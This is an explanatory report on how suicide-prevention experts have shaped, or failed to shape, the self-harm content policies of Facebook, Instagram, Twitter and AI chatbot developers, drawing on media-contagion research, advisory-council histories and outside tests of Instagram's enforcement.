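# How outside health experts have influenced, and failed to influence, the suicide and self-harm policies of platforms and AI developers

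## Suicide-prevention expertise, content policies and what counts as influence

Suicide-prevention organisations are charities, helplines, professional associations and research centres that work to prevent suicide and self-harm. For about twenty years they have advised technology companies on what users may post about suicide. More recently, they have also advised on what an AI chatbot should say to a person in crisis. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026), an account by the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) of an event at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO).

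Most of the advice concerns content policies, meaning a company's rules on what users may post or what its AI may say, and the systems that apply those rules. Companies are usually free to ignore the advice. It reaches them through private consultation, advisory councils, published guidelines and joint projects, and sometimes through newspapers, regulators and courts. Companies often say that they work with experts, but it is harder to establish whether the experts changed anything.

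### Who the experts are

Samaritans runs a helpline across the United Kingdom and Ireland, staffed by trained volunteers. Its nearest American counterpart is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a national network of crisis centres called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022. Two American charities, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education (SAVE) and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, educate the public, and the Foundation also funds research. Orygen, an institute in Melbourne, studies young people's mental health, including how they talk about suicide online. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) is a professional association with members from most of these areas of work.

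Outside health experts have different kinds of knowledge. Researchers can describe what tends to happen across a population after a certain kind of news story, but this is of limited help in deciding what to say to one person. Clinicians work with individuals and weigh what the person says, recent losses, isolation and, above all, past self-harm or suicide attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians who have it predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A system that correctly identified a hundred such people would therefore flag about 96 who would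 not die by suicide in that time. Flagging them is tolerable if it leads to an offer of help, but much less so if it leads to a police visit.

Helpline workers operate in conditions closer to a chatbot's. They talk to strangers, usually without a medical record, and the other person can leave at any moment. Crisis lines use a framework called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which is simple enough to teach to the public. The helper asks directly about suicidal thoughts, persuades the person to accept help, and refers them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one participant in their consultations wondered whether a chatbot might play this limited role and leave treatment to others.

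Lived experience is another kind of expertise, held by people who have been through a suicidal crisis or lost someone to suicide. It can contradict what seems obvious to everyone else. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. At the event IASP describes, a young panellist recalled being able to reach detailed harmful material online while a hospital patient. A product team that assumed patients were safe in hospital would be unlikely to discover this from its own data.

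The field is small, and its institutions overlap. Jo Robinson is president of IASP and head of research at Orygen. Daniel Reidenberg of SAVE co-led the writing of WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), the standard international guidance for journalists, and also appears among the testimonials on Meta's public *Suicide prevention* page. A company that lists several expert bodies as advisers may therefore be getting fewer independent opinions than the list suggests.

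### The evidence behind the advice

Much of what these organisations tell companies began as advice to newspapers. The advice is based on the Werther effect, the rise in suicides that can follow certain kinds of coverage. The effect is named after Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero dies by suicide and which contemporaries linked to imitative deaths. That early evidence was anecdotal, but systematic research began in the 1970s, and WHO now counts more than 100 studies, most of them from high-income countries.

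Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled the sounder studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. After the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies), typically over about four weeks. When reports gave the method, deaths by that same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies). The team found no clear association for reporting on suicide in general. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change in suicides, and the confidence interval included zero.

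These are observational data, so something else may have changed in the same weeks. Results varied widely between studies, and the team saw signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings more often than null ones. The reassuring result for general reporting has the weakest support. It comes from five studies with a median follow-up of one day, and it averages helpful stories with harmful ones. Even so, the contrast between the estimates matters for content policy because it suggests that the risk lies in particular ways of telling the story, above all prominence, repetition and detail about method. A platform that deleted every mention of suicide would go against this research.

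The Papageno effect is the protective counterpart, in which stories of people who come through a suicidal crisis reduce risk in those who hear them. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him that he has alternatives. The evidence for it comes from stronger study designs, but the outcomes are weaker. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined trials that randomly assigned people to see either a story of recovery or something unrelated. Among 569 participants with some vulnerability to suicide, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. There was no clear effect on willingness to seek help, and the trials followed people for four weeks at most.

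Evidence on deaths is scarcer. The most striking case in WHO's guidance is a song by the American rapper Logic whose title is the Lifeline's phone number. During the 34 days when the song drew the most public attention, the Lifeline received 6.9% more calls than past trends predicted, and the United States recorded 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides. This evidence comes from one song in one country, and few health campaigns are promoted by a hit song.

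Safe-messaging guidelines turn these findings into instructions on how to talk about suicide without raising the risk to vulnerable people. WHO published its guidance for the media in 2000 and has revised it three times, jointly with IASP. The current edition's fourteen recommendations include saying where readers can find help, reporting stories of coping, leaving out the method and location, and not reducing a death to a single cause. Samaritans' guidelines for the technology industry and Orygen's #chatsafe guidelines for young people apply similar principles online.

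*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries or regions. After the guidelines came out, news items were 33% more likely to leave out the method, 56% more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and 16% more likely to avoid a single-cause explanation. The analysis did not show a change on most of the other recommendations. Only three studies looked at deaths. Their pooled estimate was a 3% fall, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, so the guidelines may have saved many lives or none.

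WHO is more confident, crediting guidelines in Vienna with a 75% fall in the type of suicide whose coverage they addressed and a 20% fall in the city's overall rate. The Austrian results may well be real, but the 2026 analysis suggests that other countries should not count on repeating them. Scotti Requena and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. Austria's gains were clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines, whereas in parts of Canada some journalists opposed the guidelines. The team includes people who ran several of the underlying studies, so this is partly an insider's account. Still, it suggests that publishing advice achieves less than getting an organisation to adopt it, which is presumably as true of technology companies as of newspapers.

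Another problem is that people now apply this research to products it mostly did not study. The core studies measured how populations responded to news about deaths, and WHO describes research on online depictions of suicide as very limited. A private conversation with a chatbot differs even more from news coverage, since it has no mass audience and often no story about anyone else's death. The rule against describing methods is easy to apply to chatbots. For the rest of the conversation, helpline and clinical experience is probably a better guide, though nobody has tested it on chatbots for nearly as long.

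### How a content policy works

Suppose someone posts on a social network that they have been having suicidal thoughts. Several things happen next, and expert advice can influence each of them or fail to.

Meta bars users from celebrating or promoting suicide and self-harm and removes material that shows methods, but it deliberately lets people discuss their own experiences. Reidenberg, in his testimonial for the company, argues that when a platform removes a person's expression of pain, others lose a chance to help.

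The next step is detection. Software looks for worrying phrases in the post and its comments, and other users can report the post. At Meta, AI also sorts the queue so that human reviewers see the most urgent cases early. Those reviewers decide whether the post breaks a rule and whether to contact emergency services. The company can remove a post that breaks a rule. Platforms may also demote a post, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people.

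Recommendation systems are separate from content rules. They select material for users who have not asked for it, and a post that the rules allow can still be bad to show repeatedly to a vulnerable fifteen-year-old. Meta says it uses technology to "try not to recommend" posts about personal experience of suicide and self-harm, wording that does not guarantee such posts won't be recommended. According to IASP's account of the event, Robinson said that many young people have seen such content online and that much of it reached them without their looking for it, which makes recommendation at least as important as the content rules.

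The last part is the crisis referral, a message that directs a user at risk to a helpline or other human help. Companies like referrals because they are cheap and visible. Experts are less satisfied with them than they used to be. WHO warns journalists that a long list of services can overwhelm the reader, and IASP now asks for a properly funded handoff to a trained person instead of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, said platforms and AI tools already send people towards human services, often without coordination and without funding the services that receive them.

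Most of this is different for chatbots, because the company's own system writes the words. There is no user's post to take down and no other author to hold responsible. A social network can comply with its rules by removing forbidden posts, but a chatbot has to answer, so its developer must also decide what a good answer is. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation may also do harm, by leaving the user alone at the worst moment.

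They describe three layers where a developer can act. The model is the underlying system, whose behaviour developers shape through training data. The product is what the user sees, including the design of a crisis referral. The policy layer contains the company's rules and its procedures for escalating serious cases. An expert's advice might affect any of these layers, but outsiders would notice some changes more easily than others. A new helpline banner is easy to see, while a change in training may show up only when somebody runs many test conversations, a problem familiar to clinicians now working on chatbots.

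Risk is also harder to detect because it can rise and fall within a single conversation, and a system that checks messages one at a time may miss a pattern that builds over an hour. With companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a continuing, personal relationship with the user, the relevant history may span months.

### Four tests of influence

Company announcements tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

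| Claim | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | The company asked outside experts for their views | The experts confirm it, or a record shows who gave advice and on what |
| Change on paper | The company altered its written rules or public commitments | The text before and after, and a link to the advice |
| Change in practice | Outsiders can observe a difference in what the product shows, removes or says | An outside test, meaning a check by people the company neither employs nor directs, or other independent evidence |
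| Lasting change | The change in practice still works two years later, or the company kept it when keeping it was costly | A later check, or a documented occasion on which the company bore the cost |

A company can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Meta writes that it has worked with suicide-prevention experts since 2006 and reviews its AI protections with mental health experts. In that statement, Meta claims to have consulted experts but does not identify any recommendation that it accepted or rejected.

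Even the effects of consultation can be hard to trace. In March 2026 Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices for two days on AI and suicide prevention, including staff of leading AI companies and mental health organisations, and people with lived experience. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it without consent. This rule probably encourages franker discussion, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal worries and competition otherwise keep the companies from sharing much. But because of the rule, outsiders will struggle to connect later improvements in chatbots with what was said at the meeting.

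The two-year threshold is a convention, long enough for press attention to fade and for some of the staff who made a promise to move on. Most AI cases are too recent to meet it: a change that followed the March 2026 workshop could not pass before March 2028. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, published by IASP, describes the organization's taskforce on AI as still developing guidance for the technology sector. For AI developers, then, the only available test of durability is often whether the company accepted a loss to another of its interests for the sake of safety, which can be judged only where the two visibly conflicted.

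### Twitter's helpline prompt

Twitter's #ThereIsHelp, an older and simpler feature, shows how the tests can give different results. When a user searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, the top result was a message encouraging them to seek help, with contact details for a partner organisation in their country.

Consultation is fairly well documented. In 2018 Twitter named the US Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the Tokyo Suicide Prevention Center and Lifeline Korea as existing partners, and announced formal partnerships in seven more places. By 2020 it also had a group for suicide prevention and mental health within its Trust & Safety Council, a body of outside advisers. These sources establish a working relationship but are less informative about who designed what. The charities' most visible contribution was a service to which the prompt could direct users.

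Twitter made public commitments, writing that it had a responsibility to make sure users could get support on its service when they most needed it. It also changed the service itself, showing a prompt to users who typed in the search terms. In 2019 Twitter's *Supporting suicide prevention across the world* listed eleven countries and territories with the prompt and four more to come. The company later extended the feature to other subjects, including HIV and natural disasters, and some prompts reached more than 30 countries.

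Dave, Potkin and Dang (2022) reported for Reuters on 23 December 2022, in *Exclusive-Twitter removes suicide prevention feature, says it's under revamp*, that Twitter had removed its suicide-prevention feature within the past few days. Two people familiar with the matter told them that Elon Musk, who had taken over the company in October, had ordered the removal. Ella Irwin, Twitter's head of trust and safety, said after publication that the removal was temporary, and that her team was fixing and improving the prompts and expected them back the following week. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, who had served on an advisory group that Twitter had recently dissolved, was unconvinced, saying that a company would normally build the new version while the old one kept running.

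Until 18 December, AIDS United, an American charity and one of the partners, had been getting about 70 views a day on the web page that the HIV prompt linked to. Over the next five days, until the Reuters story, the page got 14 views in total, compared with the roughly 350 it would normally have had. Because these figures are for an HIV page, they don't show how many people in a suicidal crisis missed a helpline, or whether the prompt had ever prevented a death. They are still better evidence of a change in practice than a company statement, because they came from an organisation that the prompt sent people to. AIDS United and iLaw, a Thai group that the feature also promoted, both said the feature's disappearance surprised them. Dave and colleagues quoted no suicide helpline, so it is unclear how the helplines found out.

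Twitter had restored the feature by 25 December, after pressure from users and consumer safety groups, according to Inquirer Technology's *Twitter restores suicide prevention feature after Reuters report* (2022). This was sooner than Irwin had predicted, which could mean that the publicity sped up the repairs or that they were already nearly finished.

The prompt passed the two-year test for a lasting change, since it was running in 2018 and still running in mid-December 2022. But if Reuters' sources were right, a new owner could end it with one instruction, and at least two partner organisations got no warning. It had lasted through years in which nobody in charge wanted it gone, so it was less durable than the dates suggest. The prompt returned after a news story and a public outcry, when the advisory group had already been dissolved. The restored prompt would also have to run for two years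 to count as lasting, and reports from that Christmas weekend cannot show whether it did.

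## Consulting experts on draft rules: Facebook and Instagram since 2006

When a company consults outside experts, it chooses the experts and the question, decides how much of their advice to publish, and can reject that advice. Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in 2021, is an easier case to follow than most because some of the advice is on record and outsiders later tested whether Instagram enforced the resulting rules.

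### From helpline partner to regular adviser

Facebook and the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline started working together in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook users can report suicidal behavior with new online tool* (2011). In December 2011 they added a crisis chat. When a user reported a friend's worrying post, Facebook would email the friend the Lifeline's number and a link to a confidential chat with a crisis worker. According to Vibrant, which runs the Lifeline, a joint programme in 2016 also gave worried users advice on how to approach the friend.

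By March 2017 the company said it had developed its tools with SAVE, the Lifeline, Crisis Text Line and another American group, Forefront. More than 70 partners had helped it offer the tools worldwide, according to *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017).

Most of this early advice was about crisis referrals, where Facebook and the helplines had little to disagree about because Facebook could direct users to the helplines' trained people. Rules on what users may post are harder to agree on, because a stricter rule limits what people can say when they may themselves be in distress.

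### What the experts advised in 2019

In early February 2019, soon after the British press reported the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, Facebook asked a group of experts whether its rules struck the right balance. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, gave the company's account of their answers in *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (Davis, 2019). She named 18 people from ten countries, including Jo Robinson of Orygen and Daniel Reidenberg of SAVE. Many had helped develop the existing policies, so Facebook was partly asking people to review their own work.

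According to Davis, the experts unanimously said that users should be able to admit to self-harm or suicidal thoughts but not to promote them. They also warned that some graphic images could encourage self-harm even when the person posting them was describing a recovery. Facebook, which had allowed such images in that context, said it would start removing them within weeks.

According to Davis, it was unresolved whether pictures of healed scars or certain "sad memes" might also encourage self-harm. The research was incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and the experts suggested that the company keep following it.

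The Mix, a British charity for young people and one of the organisations on the list, confirmed its part. In a March 2019 post, *Facebook, Instagram, self-harm and suicide*, it wrote of "the new policy that we helped shape" and said that the two platforms had not been doing enough to keep young people safe. This is better evidence of influence than a company usually offers, because the advice and the new rule both have dates and a participant links them.

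It is less clear that the advice caused the change. Several of these experts had worked with Facebook for years while it still permitted the images, and Davis did not say whether any of them had asked for a ban before. The publicity, however, was new that winter. Most likely, press coverage made the company act and the experts influenced what it did.

Facebook then began to consult experts more regularly. Davis, in *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm*, wrote in September 2019 that the meetings had covered suicide notes, sad content and newsworthy depictions of suicide. Davis listed the limits on graphic images among changes the company had already made, though Axios' *Facebook tightens rules around self-harm images* presented them as new. Since February, Instagram had made self-harm content harder to search for and stopped recommending it in Explore,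 the part of the app that suggests posts from strangers. The company had also put a sensitivity screen, a warning that viewers must tap through, over pictures of healed scars, and had tightened its rules on eating disorders.

In October, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* that the ban would extend to fictional depictions with graphic imagery, such as drawings, memes, and scenes from films or comics. Instagram would also remove pictures of associated materials or methods, even if they showed no self-harm. By then the company was meeting academics and other experts every month.

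The company took longer to address sad content. In September 2021, more than two and a half years after the experts first discussed the sad memes, Davis announced in *Creating Hope Through Action for Suicide Prevention and Awareness* how it would treat posts that broke no rule but might trivialise suicide, death or depression. The company would leave them up but "aim to not recommend" them, a commitment that is difficult for an outsider to check.

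The changes to the written rules have lasted. Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* still credits expert consultation with the bans on graphic and fictional images and the screens over images of healed scars.

### Removal or support

The same post can affect its author and its viewers in opposite ways, so experts who want the same outcome can disagree about what to remove.

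Digitalt Ansvar (2024), a Danish organisation that studies online harms, makes a strong case for removal in a November report, which argues that Instagram could protect its users most easily by allowing no self-harm content at all. The report cites research linking exposure to such content on Instagram with a higher risk of self-harm, including among people who come across it by accident. It also describes how a supportive group can become dangerous, since members have a reason to escalate if more alarming posts attract more sympathy. One young person whom The Mix asked about the ban recalled not knowing about self-harm until they saw a picture of it online.

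The first argument for leaving posts up is that removing them may shame the people who wrote them. Removal also takes away others' chance to help, as Reidenberg argued. Mosseri wrote that online networks are often the only place where people can find others who have been through the same thing. Digitalt Ansvar cites a finding that, among people who self-harm, those who post images of it report more suicidal thoughts than those who don't. Digitalt Ansvar treats this as a reason to worry about posting, but it arguably also supports leaving posts up, because it means that removals affect people at particularly high risk. How the company treats them afterwards therefore matters a great deal.

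Facebook and Instagram tried to meet both concerns by treating different kinds of material differently.

| Material | Treatment | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Written admissions of self-harm or suicidal thoughts | Allowed, with offers of help | The author's need for support |
| Pictures of healed scars | Allowed behind a sensitivity screen (by September 2019) | Both |
| Posts that may trivialise suicide, death or depression | Allowed, but the company aims not to recommend them (2021) | Both |
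| Graphic images, even in a story of recovery | Banned (February 2019) | Viewers |
| Fictional depictions with graphic imagery | Banned (October 2019) | Viewers |
| Promotion or encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Banned throughout | Viewers |

The company also said it would keep sending sources of help to people whose posts it took down. This seems a sensible compromise and is close to what the experts asked for. However, young people told Mosseri that an image might help someone one day and upset them the next, and no rule about images can allow for that. The middle rows also depend on software telling a healed scar from a fresh injury, or a bleak joke from a plea for help.

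### Finding users at risk

In 2017 Facebook began to look for users at risk without waiting for a friend to report them. It ran a limited test in the United States in March. In November Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that Facebook was starting to extend the system to other countries, though not to the European Union, where data-protection law restricts the use of health information.

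Experts' most direct contribution to the design was a set of words and phrases that they associated with suicide, but it proved insufficient. Facebook (2018) explained that its engineers had started with simple rules based on this language, which failed when people exaggerated, for instance about their homework. The engineers therefore trained software on posts that users had previously reported, using the decisions of Facebook's reviewers as the correct answers. According to Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, the most useful examples were posts that had worried other users but that reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk. Training on these posts enabled the software to distinguish real distress from similar language.

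The software scores the text of a post and the comments beneath it. Comments asking where someone is suggest more urgency than comments offering to talk at any time. The software then combines these scores with details such as the time and the day of the week. If the result is high enough, the post goes to a trained reviewer, who can show the user helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask the local emergency services to visit and check whether the person is safe.

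Rosen reported more than 100 such checks in one month of 2017, and Card more than 1,000 by September 2018. At the end of that year Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in twelve months. If the company's counts are right, its practice changed on a large scale, but the counts don't show how many of the people were in danger or whether the visits helped them.

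Critics objected most to these visits. Advisory Board (2019), summarising a New York Times investigation, described a woman whom police forced to go to hospital for a screening although she said she was not having suicidal thoughts. People in danger sometimes deny it, so the flag may have been right, but the case shows that a flag can lead to a forced hospital screening. In some countries a police visit is itself dangerous. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who counted 1,362 people with mental health problems killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020. That total covers police encounters of every kind and does not show how many, if any, followed a referral from Facebook.

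John Torous, a psychiatrist, and Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, praised Facebook's goal but objected to the lack of consent. They argued that the company should follow the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts. Torous told CNN that the average user might not know the screening was happening, in a report that CBS News published as *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*.

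In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Mason Marks, a legal scholar with a medical degree, explains why nobody had required this. He distinguishes between hospitals' predictions, which are based on medical records, and companies' predictions, which are based on people's online behaviour. In the United States, privacy law and ethics boards govern the hospitals' work, but almost nothing governs the companies', even though both may reach the same conclusion about the same person.

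In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks concluded that the risks were high and the benefits unclear, and that Facebook should do less monitoring for suicide risk. In *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks later recommended letting users opt in or out and allowing predictions to trigger only gentle interventions.

Facebook replied that speed was crucial and that it preferred to err on the side of offering help. It said the software did not collect health data or measure a person's overall risk of suicide. "We're not doctors," Dan Muriello, a Facebook engineer, said in Card's article. John Draper, the Lifeline's director, praised the company as "way ahead of the pack"; his organisation had advised Facebook and received funding from it. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*,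 Toomey called Marks's case for medical-style regulation misguided and alarmist.

Toomey's warning is persuasive if the system does good, but nobody seems to have established that it does. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of the research, concluded that large, well-designed studies were needed to show whether such software reduces suicides. Until they do, helpline prompts are easier to justify than police visits. Facebook's replies also leave the consent objection largely unanswered, because even if the company is right about the urgency, it can still tell its users what it is doing.

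The dispute shows that a company choosing its own advisers can receive sincere and competent support while hearing little from a whole field. The partners Facebook named in 2017 were all suicide-prevention or crisis organisations, which would naturally favour reaching more people. The strongest objections came from specialists in privacy, law and medical ethics whom the company had not listed as partners.

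### Two outside tests of Instagram

Digitalt Ansvar tested the rules on images in 2024. Its researchers set up ten Instagram accounts, five for supposed adults and five for under-18s, which followed one another and commented on one another's posts. The accounts shared 85 posts about self-harm in four weekly rounds, and the posts became steadily more explicit. The team staged all the material with practical effects, and the accounts were private, so no real user could see it.

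Instagram removed none of the 85 posts. It also sent the accounts no warnings or offers of help, even though some comments encouraged other members to harm themselves.

The first round of posts did not clearly break the rules, because it consisted of images with text that mentioned self-harm, which Meta deliberately allows people to discuss. The last round is harder to excuse, because its 16 images and four videos depicted severe self-harm, which the rules had banned in any context since 2019. The injuries were fake, but the October 2019 rule also covers graphic fiction.

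The researchers then ran their own commercial-style check on the images, using software trained to recognise self-harm. It flagged 31 of the 81 images (38%), and 14 of the 16 most explicit (88%). Digitalt Ansvar concluded that Instagram could have detected the material and had chosen not to. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so because the team did not report how often the software would flag harmless pictures, which matters for a platform with billions of uploads.

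Finally, the team created two accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, and each followed one member of the network. Instagram then suggested the remaining members to both. The recommendation system may have based these suggestions only on which accounts followed one another, not on what they had in common, but the effect on a 13-year-old would be the same.

The experiment is small and covers one closed network, so it cannot show what share of self-harm content Instagram misses overall. Moderation may be especially weak in private spaces. Axios reported in 2019 that Facebook did not proactively screen private groups for the newly banned material and relied on members to report it. Members are unlikely to do so if they all want the material there.

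In September 2025, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reported a broader test of Instagram's protections for teenagers. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Facebook and later advised Instagram, ran the test with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the report with three campaigning organisations, two of them founded by bereaved parents.

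The testers used accounts that posed as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers to test 47 of the 53 items on Meta's own list of safety announcements. They rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a user could get around it in under three minutes. Yellow meant the feature worked with serious limitations, and green meant it worked as described. They rated 30 features red, nine yellow and eight green. All eight features meant to protect teenagers from sensitive content, including suicide and self-harm, were red.

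Some of the safeguards failed even when no one tried to evade them. Instagram recommended self-harm content to the test accounts under its strictest setting, and its search box suggested related terms and accounts. The search protections failed when a query contained a small typing error. In one case, Meta's AI assistant identified a misspelled query as a sign of self-harm, while the search results on the same screen listed accounts devoted to self-harm. Marking a post as "not interested" had no meaningful effect on which posts appeared next.

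The three-minute standard is strict, so a red rating does not always mean a feature is useless. A search block that a determined teenager can defeat may still protect one who isn't trying to get around it. The campaigning partners also want tougher laws, which gives them an interest in the result. But the testers recorded their screens, and Jeff Horwitz, reporting for Reuters, confirmed some of the findings with separate tests.

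Horwitz also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff had warned within the previous year that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of self-harm and eating-disorder content. As a result, according to the documents, Meta could not reliably keep its promise to avoid promoting suicide-glorifying content to teenagers. This makes neglect a more plausible explanation for the Danish result, although the documents do not mention that experiment.

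Meta called the 2025 findings misleading and "dangerously speculative". It said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The testers had faulted a filter for letting an abusive message through. Meta said the filter was only ever meant for message requests, according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Horwitz reported that Meta had addressed its staff's concerns about search terms by combining a new automated system with human input.

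Davis defended the recommendation system itself that month in an interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. She argued that a feed without personalisation would be less safe because nothing would filter it, and pointed out that teenagers could reset their recommendations.

Meta's general reply is compatible with the test results, because teenagers may well see less harmful content than before even though the protections still fail in the ways the testers recorded. The Fairplay report states that it does not measure how often teenagers see such content, and Meta's statement, as quoted, gave no figures that would settle whether they now see less of it.

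### What the removal figures leave out

The figures Meta does publish seem to show otherwise. Davis wrote that from April to June 2019, the company acted on more than 1.5 million pieces of suicide and self-harm content on Facebook and found over 95% of them before a user reported them. On Instagram it acted on more than 800,000 and found over 77% first. "Acted on" includes adding a sensitivity screen or showing a post to fewer people. By 2024 Meta put the share it found first at 99.7%, and Digitalt Ansvar contrasted that figure with its own result of zero.

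Both can be correct, because Meta's percentage covers only the posts that it acted on. It is the share of those posts that Meta found first, and it leaves out posts that nobody found.

Suppose users upload 1,000 posts that break the rules, and the company's software catches 100 of them. Users report one in a hundred of the remaining 900, and the company removes those nine too. It has now acted on 109 posts and found 92% of them itself, while 891 are still up. The share would be even higher if users reported less. Low reporting is a realistic assumption, because Meta once estimated, according to Fairplay, that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences. That estimate covers all kinds of harm, and the rate for self-harm content may differ.

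The rise from 77% to 99.7% might therefore reflect much better detection, fewer user reports, or both. The 99.7% figure is easy to misread, and even Digitalt Ansvar took it as a claim that Meta removes nearly all such content.

Finding out how much a company misses requires a different kind of measurement, such as asking a representative sample of users what they have seen. Meta has run such a survey, which it called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Fairplay asks Meta to repeat the survey for the weaknesses the testers found, and to publish the questions, method and anonymised data.

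## Advisory councils and their power over product decisions

An advisory council is a standing group of outside experts that a company appoints and consults but need not obey. Meta has one for suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set one up for well-being in 2025. Companies often mention their councils when they launch a product or answer a critic. The members' power depends mostly on five features.

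An advisory council's power over product decisions depends partly on who appoints its members, since whoever appoints them can usually dismiss them too. Timing also matters, because a council can change more if it hears about a product before the company has committed to it. Members who can't see the company's data can comment on a rule but not on how often it works. If the company publishes the council's advice, outsiders can tell when the company has ignored it. A council would also have more power if it could block a decision, but none of the groups below could.

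### A resignation from Meta's group

Lotte Rubæk left Meta's expert group on suicide and self-harm in March 2024, after more than three years as a member. She leads the self-injury team in child and adolescent psychiatry for Denmark's capital region. "I no longer believe that our voice has a real positive impact," she wrote in her resignation letter, according to The Guardian's *Leading adviser quits over Instagram's failure to remove self-harm content* (2024).

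Meta had approached her in December 2020, after she publicly criticised the company over an Instagram network linked to the suicides of young women in Norway and Denmark. She accepted because she hoped to make the platform safer. She said that when she left, the network was still running, Meta had ignored her suggestions, and she had concluded that the panel was for show. She also wondered whether the company had invited her in order to soften her criticism.

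Her emails support part of this account. In October 2021 she told Martin Ruby, Meta's head of public policy in the Nordic countries, that she had reported a potentially harmful image and Instagram had replied that it had too few moderators to look at it. The image stayed up. Ruby answered the next month that staff were looking into it but "it is not that simple", and that Meta was taking a closer look at the network. Rubæk's patients had similar experiences. One reported an image and saw it vanish, then found it again through a friend's account, which suggested that Instagram had hidden it only from her.

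The emails show a slow response, but they don't establish Rubæk's explanation that Meta puts users' attention and the money it brings ahead of their safety. Meta publicly listed 24 members of the group, and one resignation doesn't show what the others thought.

Meta replied that it had consulted experts for many years and that their feedback had helped it make significant progress. It said it had made many updates after discussion with its advisers, including a recent decision to stop showing teenagers posts that discuss suicide and self-harm, even when someone they follow has shared them.

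This restriction is substantial, but it addresses a somewhat different complaint. It covers discussion, which Meta's rules allow, whereas Rubæk objected mainly to images of self-harm, and Instagram had banned graphic images in 2019. The restriction may not have worked well either, given the poor results for Instagram's teen protections in Fairplay's report the following year.

Rubæk's account can be reconciled with that of The Mix, the British charity that was pleased with the policy it had helped to shape in 2019. The Mix was describing how Facebook wrote a rule, while Rubæk was describing what happened once the rule was in place. Experts who advise on what a rule should allow have little influence over the staffing, software and response times that largely determine whether the company enforces it. Rubæk based her argument on her own reports and her patients' stories. To make a stronger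 case, she would have needed to know how many reports Instagram received, how many were reviewed and how long the rest waited.

### The end of Twitter's council

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, founded in 2016, was much larger, with around 100 outside organisations working on problems from child exploitation to suicide. On 12 December 2022, about six weeks after Elon Musk took over, Twitter told the members by email that it had dissolved the council. They had been due to meet company staff that day.

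Twitter's helpline prompt disappeared the following week. The council's members only gave advice, so they could not have stopped Musk from removing it, but they might have been able to ask the company about it. Instead, Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a former member, objected through Reuters.

The new owner may have dissolved the council because it had enough power to be a nuisance, but it is just as likely that he was cutting costs and thought it useless. Its members had no say in the decision, so whatever influence they had built up over six years depended on who owned the company.

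### Eighteen experts on cosmetic filters

Outsiders seldom find out what a company's advisers told it, but the advice Meta received about Instagram filters that mimic the effects of cosmetic surgery came up at a trial in Los Angeles. The chief executive's reasons for departing from that advice are also on record. The dispute over the filters is about body image rather than suicide, and the 18 experts Meta consulted were assessing one product feature, not serving as a standing council.

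Meta temporarily banned beauty filters on Instagram, then lifted the ban despite experts' concerns. The experts had advised that the filters could harm teenage girls, Hinchliffe reported in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (2026). Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman who was suing Meta, said in court that all 18 experts had raised concerns, according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026).

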